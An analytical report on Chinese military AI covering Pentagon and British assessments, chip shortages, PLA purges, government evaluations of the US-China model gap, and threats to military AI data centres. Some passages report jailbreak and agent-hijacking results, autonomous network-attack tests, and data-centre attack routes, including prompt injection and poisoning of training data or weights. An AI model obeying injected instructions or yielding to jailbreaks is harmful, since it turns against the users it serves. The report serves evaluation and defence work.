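Much of the concern about Chinese language models is based on inference. The Department of War reported that the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed, but it gave no test results and no estimate of the gap's size. It then listed three ways such models are useful to armed forces: writing code for cyber operations, answering questions to help commanders make decisions, and tailoring synthetic content for influence operations.

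In this list, the department was describing what language models can do for any military. In a separate sentence, it said that China continued to invest in military AI for uncrewed systems, intelligence collection and analysis, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. It did not say in either passage that PLA units were using language models for these jobs.

Better AI models strengthen the PLA only if it can obtain them, adapt them to its own data and networks, persuade officers to use them, and gain a real advantage from doing so. Open-weight models are easy to obtain, and the House committees' findings suggest that some units have begun adapting them. There is much less public evidence about whether officers rely on the adapted models or fight better because of them.

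The inference is most convincing for cyber operations. The department judged that commercial AI would "probably" improve some of the PLA's offensive and defensive cyber work. Hackers can use a general coding model with little modification, whereas a targeting system needs sensors, secure communications and crews who have practised with it. Civilian progress should therefore help the PLA's hackers sooner than its ships and missile brigades.

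### The British view

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, concentrates on hacking. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its November 2026 review, the NCSC considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors are trying to achieve, but "highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they operate".

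The NCSC also said that China was likely the best equipped to carry out AI-powered cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026) cites British press reports of the NCSC's judgement that AI will "probably" enable a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028.

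The two judgements together are not a prediction that China will attack, although news reports make them look like one by putting them side by side. Most ransomware attackers, who lock a victim's computers and demand money to unlock them, are criminals, so China can be the best-equipped country without being the most likely source of such an attack. The publicity also left out some of the uncertainty, because "probably" leaves plenty of room for doubt, but the headline of the agency's press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, says that Britain is "facing" such attacks within two years.

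The public evidence behind the general warning mostly concerns software flaws. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said that AI had made it possible to find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale, but had not created new ways to attack Britain. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that use such flaws. The British press also quoted the review's prediction that countries including China would "start using AI routinely in cyber-attacks", which implies that they were not yet doing so in late 2026.

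The NCSC's judgement that China is best equipped covers the country's civilian intelligence services and private contractors as well as the PLA, since all of them hack foreign networks. It is therefore better evidence about the threat to a British data centre than about how well a Chinese brigade would fight.

Other public statements by allied services are broader still. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. Fortune (2026) reported that GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in May that Britain and its allies had a "narrowing window" to stay ahead. Her remark implies that she thought they were still ahead, but she was talking about Russia as well as China, and about much more than AI.

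### Chips

A shortage of advanced chips is the best-documented limit on Chinese AI. The Department of War judged that China's AI sector was still short of high-performance chips in 2024, and it described five ways China was trying to get around the shortage.

| What China is doing | Example in the Pentagon's report |
|---|---|
| Getting more from weaker chips | In mid-2024 DeepSeek described software and hardware changes that it said made its cluster of older Nvidia A100 chips much more effective |
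| Stockpiling | DeepSeek and its parent company held about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Huawei about a year's supply of the fast memory that AI chips need |
| Buying through shell companies | Huawei obtained about two million processor dies, the main component of its Ascend 910B chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC |
| Building its own industry | Huawei's founder said that a group of companies aimed to bring 70 per cent of the supply chain into China by 2028 |
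| Acquiring foreign staff and designs, legally or illegally | None |

Private analysts had published very similar figures for the stockpiles and the dies in early 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether the department confirmed these figures from secret sources or copied them. The department also wrote that China was trying to obtain Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through intermediaries, but its only example was Huawei's purchase from TSMC.

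The chip shortage matters most for training frontier models and running them for many users, and much less for the small models that drones use. China's military can also claim priority when chips are scarce, so a shortage that slows DeepSeek may not slow the PLA as much. Still, PLA tenders for American-designed chips suggest that its own units are short of them.

### Purges

The Pentagon's report gives much more detail about corruption in the PLA than about the PLA's AI. By early 2025, eight of the 42 military members of the Communist Party's Central Committee chosen in October 2022 had lost their posts or were under investigation. The same was true of at least 26 current or former managers at state-owned arms suppliers. Investigators had also removed senior leaders in every regional command. In January 2026, after the period the report covers, China announced an investigation into Zhang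 Youxia, its most senior general.

The removals affected people who buy and design weapons. Li Shangfu, removed as defence minister in 2023, had earlier run the PLA's equipment development department. The lead designer of the J-20 fighter came under investigation in January 2025. The Department of War links corrupt procurement to missile silos with faulty lids and possibly to the sinking of a new submarine at its pier. It gives no example involving AI, but the same officials and suppliers handle much of the PLA's new technology. Faulty software may also be easier to hide than a faulty silo lid, because a model can do well in a staged demonstration but fail in unfamiliar conditions.

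China added to the disruption in April 2024 by dissolving the Strategic Support Force, which had run its military space, cyber and information units, and dividing the work among separate forces. One of them now manages the networks that any PLA-wide AI system would depend on. The department thought the cyber and information units were probably still dealing with organisational problems, but it found the overall effect of the purges hard to judge. The PLA was still making progress towards its 2027 goals, and it could emerge stronger if the campaign reduces corruption.

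### Data and trust in machines

American assessments often treat data as a Chinese strength. The U.S. Intelligence Community lists China's extensive datasets among the reasons it is adopting AI rapidly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers turning data "into assets and ammunition". But records of Chinese shoppers and drivers are of little use for training a system to find an American submarine or predict what an enemy commander will do.

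In the journal articles that CSET studied, Chinese specialists complained of trouble collecting and managing military data, and of weaknesses in sensors and networks. The articles are several years old, and the problem has probably eased in some areas. China has hundreds of surveillance satellites, and its ships and aircraft now operate around Taiwan almost constantly, so the PLA should have plenty of peacetime images of foreign ships and aircraft. But it has almost no recent combat data of its own. Simulations can fill part of the gap, but a model trained on them will reflect their designers' assumptions.

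Dishonest reporting makes the problem worse. In March 2024 He Weidong, then one of the PLA's top two generals, criticised poor equipment and false reports to the military leadership. If units exaggerate their readiness or exercise results, a model trained on those records will learn the exaggerations.

The evidence that officers distrust machine decisions is weaker. Some writers in CSET's collection worried about systems whose reasoning people cannot inspect, and about AI misjudging a situation and escalating a conflict. China has also affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, though many governments with no particular distrust of AI would agree.

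The PLA's organisation may also matter. Multi-Domain Precision Warfare relies on centralised command, and the Communist Party puts great emphasis on its officers' loyalty. AI that gives headquarters a clearer picture fits this system well, but a weapon that chooses its own targets fits less well because it takes decisions away from people the party can question and punish. This is only an inference from how the PLA works, and the tenders give some reason to doubt it. PLA units have repeatedly asked for software to help with command and targeting, so any distrust has not stopped them from experimenting.

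## How government testers measure the gap between Chinese and American models

Unlike the Pentagon, CAISI publishes test results to support its claims about the gap between Chinese and American models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Since September 2025 it has released evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Its best-known finding, from May 2026, is that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

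### What CAISI does with a new model

For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the open-weight model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They ran it on cloud servers they controlled rather than through Z.ai's online service, so the company could not see the questions or swap in another version of the model. To check their set-up, they reproduced scores that Z.ai had published on two well-known tests. They also used Z.ai's recommended settings, including a special prompt for mathematics, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower.

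The best American models have private weights, so CAISI accesses them through cloud services. When it measures ability, it uses versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, because otherwise a model that refused to help with a hacking task would look like one that couldn't do it.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests in five fields, and committed to the tests before it had the results. The scores below are percentages.

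| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
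| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro scored close to the American models in science and mathematics. Most of the gap came from the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The mathematics tests now barely distinguish the three models, because all of them score above 90 per cent.

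Public test questions spread across the internet along with their answers, and developers train models on internet text, so a model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Developers can also train on very similar tasks to raise a particular score. CAISI therefore built PortBench itself and keeps it private. For ARC-AGI-2, it used a set of questions that only a few outside parties may have seen.

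V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public software test and by 34 on PortBench, which is not public. The gap may be wider on PortBench because DeepSeek trained towards the public test, or because PortBench is harder. V4 Pro also trailed by 39 points on the hacking puzzles, even though they are public (its score is an estimate from a sample of the puzzles). Secret questions are also slightly less secret when testers put them to an American model, because they pass through computers that its developer or a cloud partner runs.

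### From test scores to months

CAISI combines the tests with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73 per cent of the time and a model one unit below it 27 per cent. If a is 3, these figures become 95 and 5 per cent.

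Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so a computer finds the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. CAISI uses the simplest version of the theory, in which the slope a is the same for every task, and gives each of the five fields equal weight. The research group Epoch AI estimates a different slope for each test in its own index, so a test that separates models sharply has more influence on the result.

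The lag is the time since the American frontier had the same θ as the Chinese model has now. In an illustrative case, the American frontier gains 1.2 units of ability a year and the best Chinese model is 0.8 units behind:

0.8 ÷ 1.2 × 12 months = 8 months

If the measured gap of 0.8 units could be wrong by 0.2 in either direction, the lag is between 6 and 10 months. The lag also depends on how fast American models improve. If the frontier were gaining 1.6 units a year, the same gap would be a lag of only 6 months, although the Chinese model would be no closer in ability.

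CAISI rates models on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of 28. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves nine times in ten, V4 Pro should succeed about four times in ten. If the gap corresponds to eight months, the frontier was gaining roughly 690 points a year, and the two margins of error together amount to less than a month.

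The choice of tests matters much more than this statistical error. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

### Five evaluations in ten months

CAISI's first report on Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three from DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 tests. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American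 models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions to divert them from the user's task.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". But CAISI warned that the results were preliminary, that its measurements had known limitations, and that it was not declaring any model superior in general, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

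In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 each solved 40 per cent, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent. On one mathematics test, Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by 93.1 to 91.8. The testers also measured censorship by counting how often answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

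CAISI went on to evaluate V4 Pro in May 2026 and GLM-5.2 in July. It found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2. Z.ai had reported that its model scored between two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, on standard coding tests. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, against 60.7 per cent for Opus 4.8. CAISI (2026) published this assessment on 17 July, one day after Moonshot announced a stronger model, Kimi K3.

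The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar result on hacking with its own tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and American models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and also tested them in simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old American models on the short tasks and a model nearly seven months old in the networks. The institute therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

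The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited the testers to a few hacking tests. One was *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11, and the best American models 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network without human help.

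The testers also asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker wants, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. CAISI and UK AISI did not convert these results into a gap in months. Their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is based only on this set of flaws, so it is much less certain than the estimates for earlier models.

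Z.ai's next model seems to have closed much of the remaining gap. In August the company said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its November report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

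The committees concluded that no one can still assume a safe six-month lead in cyber security. Their own example shows a lag of about five months, only slightly less than six. But if the American developer is right, Z.ai matched one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded, and then let anyone download the model. The committees also wrote that NIST had identified Z.ai's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. They probably meant GLM-5.3, since Kimi K3 had already overtaken GLM-5.2.

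### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model's score and counted back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest in spring 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

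In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, many of which are also the best Chinese models, trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points on the same index, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also calculates that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, a rate at which 8 points would take nearly seven months rather than four. The two figures probably differ because progress comes in jumps. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points widens immediately. The lag in months starts near zero, because the Americans were at the Chinese level only the day before, and grows as time passes.

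The release of Kimi K3 produced the widest disagreement about the gap so far. The evaluation company Arena ranked it above the newest American models at designing the visible parts of websites, and Axios concluded in a headline that *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also concluded that China had caught up and that the conventional estimate of six to eight months was out of date (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). But web design is one of Kimi K3's greatest strengths, and CAISI and UK AISI had tested it on hacking, where it was much weaker.

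The online commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind American models on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a provisional version of Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis chooses the weight of each test by hand and gives 58 per cent of the total to agentic tasks and fairly short coding tasks. Epoch AI's method accounts for each test's difficulty. scaling01 considers the longer lag a better guide to general ability and the shorter one a better guide to everyday usefulness.

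All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Another measure is how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. Using the trend on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. GLM-5.3 apparently matched it in September 2026, but only at writing exploits, and the forecast was about general ability.

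Some estimates are percentages, which are harder to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 1.7 per cent in February 2025, using a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent.

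A percentage gap on a voting leaderboard has almost no meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the leader has 1,400 points, a gap of 1.7 per cent is 24 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer about 53 times in 100. If the operator added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1 per cent even though the models had not changed. People also vote on ordinary questions, which both models may answer well. A model that is slightly behind on such a leaderboard can therefore still be several months behind on difficult work.

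Some analysts expect the gap to widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested a lag of up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Distillation has probably helped Chinese developers keep up. A 2026 study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a range of 3 to 12 months, which includes nearly every other estimate.

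### Objections to the tests and the cost comparison

Developers publish the tests that suit them. Moonshot reported 35 results for Kimi K3, and scaling01 points out that 24 of them measured vision or work as an agent, while none measured hacking, biology or how well the model handles very long documents. CAISI addresses this problem well by committing to its tests in advance, but it still has to decide which tests to include. Giving abstract puzzles the same weight as hacking makes sense for a general score, but much less sense for a military assessment.

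Changing the list of tests can also make the gap appear to change. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on every non-hacking test that CAISI gave both models. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, an American model released four months after GPT-5. By July CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, which had made up a fifth of the overall weighting. Some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may therefore come from the new list.

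CAISI's claims about cost are easier to criticise. NIST announced in September 2025 that DeepSeek lagged in cost as well as performance, citing one American model that did similar work for 35 per cent less on average. One cheaper model is evidence that American users had a better bargain available, but not that DeepSeek was expensive by industry standards.

CAISI explained in May 2026 that it had excluded American models that were clearly worse than V4 Pro on public tests or cost clearly more per token (a short piece of text). This left only GPT-5.4 mini for comparison. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. UK AISI instead compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, an older American flagship of similar hacking ability. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28. CAISI's approach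 suits a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model. The British figures are more useful for estimating what an attacker saves by using a Chinese model instead of an American flagship.

The security comparisons have a weakness too. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested American models with all their public safeguards on and Chinese models with no added protection, because someone who downloads a model gets none. The results fairly describe the risk to that user but exaggerate the difference between the models themselves.

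### The Khanna letter

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August 2026 about CAISI's leadership and what it had stopped publishing. In April the administration had removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST was filling in. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Khanna first says that Fall resigned but later cites public reporting that the White House ousted him.

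In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Khanna also complained, citing Chow (2026), that CAISI no longer published results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. CAISI's publications support this complaint, as its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking has a section on censorship but those of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 do not. Under the government's AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study the subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves it some room to keep results private.

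He asked Lutnick to justify the changes of leadership and respond to reports that officials had blocked the publication of some CAISI assessments. He also asked how the department would measure the risks from open-weight Chinese models without a permanent director, and whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda. He wanted answers by 1 September. The reports of blocked assessments matter most to anyone who relies on CAISI's figures, because if officials can hold back results, the published evaluations may not be a fair sample of what the testers found.

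### What the tests leave out

Estimates of how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones usually compare release dates. American companies often use a model internally for some time before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release. scaling01 suspects that American laboratories were holding back even stronger models when Kimi K3 appeared. If so, the real American lead was longer than the measured one, though Chinese laboratories presumably have unreleased models as well.

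CAISI's methods also depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish weights. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, CAISI would have to leave a model untested or use the company's online service, where the company could see the questions and might recognise the tester. Testers would learn less, as they did in the limited trial of Kimi K3 before its weights came out.

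CAISI also cannot test a version that the PLA has adapted. The House committees estimate that removing an open-weight model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A PLA unit could also train the model further on classified reports and radar data, which could make it much better at the unit's work than the public version. Other changes, such as shrinking the model to fit the computers on a ship, could make it worse.

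None of CAISI's tests resembles most military work. The simulated network attack comes closest, but it has no defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the CNAS study concluded that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had so far kept them from wide deployment. CAISI's scores also do not account for the chip shortage, which limits how many users China's best models can serve.

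## What a spy could take from a military AI data centre, and by what routes

China's intelligence services cannot download the best American models the way CAISI downloads Chinese ones, so they would have to steal them. They might also want the secret data behind a military model, the methods its developers used, or the questions officers ask it. A spy could also do harm by tampering with the model without taking anything, so security specialists count its integrity as an asset too.

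### The assets

The American research organisation RAND (2024) chose to study weights first because they contain the results of all the expensive work of developing a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, with no monitoring or restrictions. A stolen chatbot would lose much of its value within a year or so, since Chinese developers are only months behind, but a military model stays worth studying for as long as the armed forces use it. An adversary with a copy of a target-recognition model, for example, could test camouflage against the model until it found some that worked.

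A spy could also steal training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one working model. It cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year's lead in methods would let 10,000 chips do the work of about 28,000, which would matter a great deal to a country short of chips. However, a single method is unlikely to provide a whole year's lead, and the thief would still need chips, data and good engineers. A military site that only runs finished models also holds few of these methods, most of which are in the developers' offices and code or known to their staff.

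The record of what officers ask an AI model is more valuable to a spy at sites on classified networks, where the questions themselves will often be secret. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven AI companies to put their models on such networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). Operators may also have to store the questions, because security and auditing often require logs of users' requests and the model's answers, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft guide from NIST (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The logs help to catch intruders, but they also gather the most revealing material in one place.

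Integrity is the hardest asset to check. An adversary might corrupt the training data or alter the finished weights so that the model fails on certain subjects and works normally otherwise. An operator who notices strange answers may have trouble telling such tampering from a faulty chip. Guo and Tomlinson warn that defective chips sometimes pass factory tests and then return wrong results without any error message.

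### When the model itself becomes secret

The Pentagon has discussed letting AI companies train special versions of their models on classified data, MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026. According to a summary by The Decoder, models on classified networks had until then been able to read secret documents but not learn from them, and the Pentagon would first test the training on unclassified data. Copies of the companies' models would be trained in a data centre cleared for classified projects, while the originals stayed outside (Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*). The Pentagon hopes the training will make the models more accurate, but the risk is that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments "could become embedded into the models themselves", according to the MIT Technology Review article (excerpted in beSpacific's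 *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*).

All three accounts are based on that one article, which relies on an unnamed defence official. They describe a plan, and none reports that training had begun.

When a model uses a secret document to answer a question, its weights stay the same, so the model holds no trace of the document once the operator deletes it and the temporary records of the session. Training on secret documents changes the weights. The model can then repeat passages from those documents, or combine facts from many of them into something more sensitive than any one document.

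Nobody can reliably search the billions of numbers that make up an AI model for a particular secret. Guo and Tomlinson note that the opacity of AI models makes it hard to prove that a model has not memorised sensitive information. A cautious operator would therefore treat the model as no less secret than the most secret document it learned from. Every backup and copy saved during training would then be equally secret, and the operator could not move the model to a less protected network.

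A second difficulty is that intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments, and an officer cleared for one is not allowed to see another. A model trained on several compartments could reveal the contents of one to someone cleared only for another, even with no spy involved. Using a separate model for each compartment would avoid this, but each would be trained on less information.

### Who might try

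RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" by the people, time and money behind them. The classes apply to individual operations, so a large intelligence service can mount attacks in any class.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
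| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies; also insiders |
| 4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state hacking groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

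Insiders are in class 3, even though they may have little money or technical skill, because they start with access that outsiders have to work for. Attackers in classes 4 and 5 can also use state powers, such as legal cover and intercepting communications.

China's main services belong at the top of this scale. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, lists the PLA's Strategic Support Force and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, as examples of the most capable attackers. China had dissolved the Strategic Support Force a year earlier.

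Neither service would treat every target as a top priority. RAND estimates that the leading countries can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but class 5 covers only a handful of their most important operations. A data centre holding a frontier model trained on American secrets might well qualify for class 5, while one used to answer personnel questions for the Army probably would not.

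*Taking a Bigger Byte* (Lin, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission by a technology company's chief executive, describes how the Chinese services divide the work. The Ministry of State Security often seeks foreign intelligence and long-lasting secret access. The PLA's spying relates more to modernising its forces and to military logistics, while the Ministry of Public Security is more concerned with domestic control and Chinese critics abroad. Private contractors hack on state orders and on their own initiative, and may sell the results to several state customers. Many of their operations would fit class 3.

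China seems to have plenty of hackers. The FBI's director told Congress in January 2024 that they outnumbered the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to one, from which RAND inferred a workforce of more than 175,000. He probably chose the ratio for effect, but even a tenth of that workforce could run several class 5 operations at once, if enough of them had the rare skills required.

The evidence is stronger for the lower classes of attacker than for the upper ones. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who agreed much more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can do. Many of the national security experts among them said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

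### Four purposes of a break-in

Theft means copying something, and the attacker can leave once the copy is out. Surveillance means staying to watch users' questions and the model's answers in real time. Sabotage damages the equipment or the model. Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access now to disrupt the site in a later crisis.

A defender who finds an intruder may be unable to tell these purposes apart, because the same access can serve all of them. Lin argues that Chinese groups stay quietly in a network partly to learn how it works and what depends on it, and partly to keep the option of acting later. An intruder who has copied nothing may therefore be more dangerous in wartime than one who has copied a lot.

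The size of model weights is an obstacle to stealing them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that frontier models take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise one or pass it on in conversation. A two-terabyte model, for example, would take about four and a half hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit a second, or 18 and a half days if an intruder limited the flow to 10 megabits a second to avoid attention. Training methods lack this protection because an employee can explain some of them in a few sentences.

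### Four zones of computers

NIST's draft guide, SP 800-239, is the most detailed official account of how attackers could reach these assets. Guo, of NIST's Computer Security Division, and Tomlinson, of CAISI, wrote the draft, and NIST invited comments on it until 25 September 2026. NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems agree. A classified Pentagon site would therefore not have to follow the guide, but it would use much the same equipment. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones, and many of the threats they list cross from one zone to another.

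Users and administrators enter through the *access zone*, where a gateway checks their identity, filters their requests and passes them to the model. The gateway's main weaknesses are poor identity checks and badly configured connections, which are also found in other computer systems. Other threats exist only because the gateway leads to a model. An attacker with an ordinary account can collect answers in bulk to train a cheaper imitation (distillation), or send requests so demanding that they slow the service for everybody. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the model reads, to try to make it follow them instead of its real ones. Language models are especially vulnerable because they usually have to read text from strangers.

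Administrators run the site from the *management zone*, where they assign work to machines, control accounts and watch for intruders. Somebody who takes over the zone can use the operator's own tools against the site. A separate network connects the zone to the baseboard management controllers, small processors on the servers' main circuit boards. Staff use these controllers to restart or repair a server remotely, even when its main system isn't working. The controllers can also change how the server starts and install new firmware, the basic software built into hardware. Researchers have found flaws in them that leak passwords or let an outsider take full control.

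Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data centre. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, where most security software can't inspect it. Malicious code there can survive even if staff wipe a server and reinstall its software, or replace its disks.

The *computing zone* holds the AI chips, their fast memory and the networks that connect them. Ordinary encryption protects data only while it is stored or moving, so it does not protect the weights and users' questions while the chips are processing them. When customers share chips, one may break out of its allotted space or find remnants of another's data in memory that was not cleared. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can make a model much less accurate by disturbing a chip's memory. Attackers can also get in through the software, because developers build on large amounts of free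 code that other people maintain. In December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious component into the supply chain of PyTorch, one of the most widely used AI toolkits.

The *storage zone* holds the training data, the finished weights and the copies saved during training, so it has the largest collection of files worth stealing. A saboteur might add poisoned training data, which can make a model unreliable. Storage also has to exchange data with the outside world, because many AI systems look up current documents before they answer.

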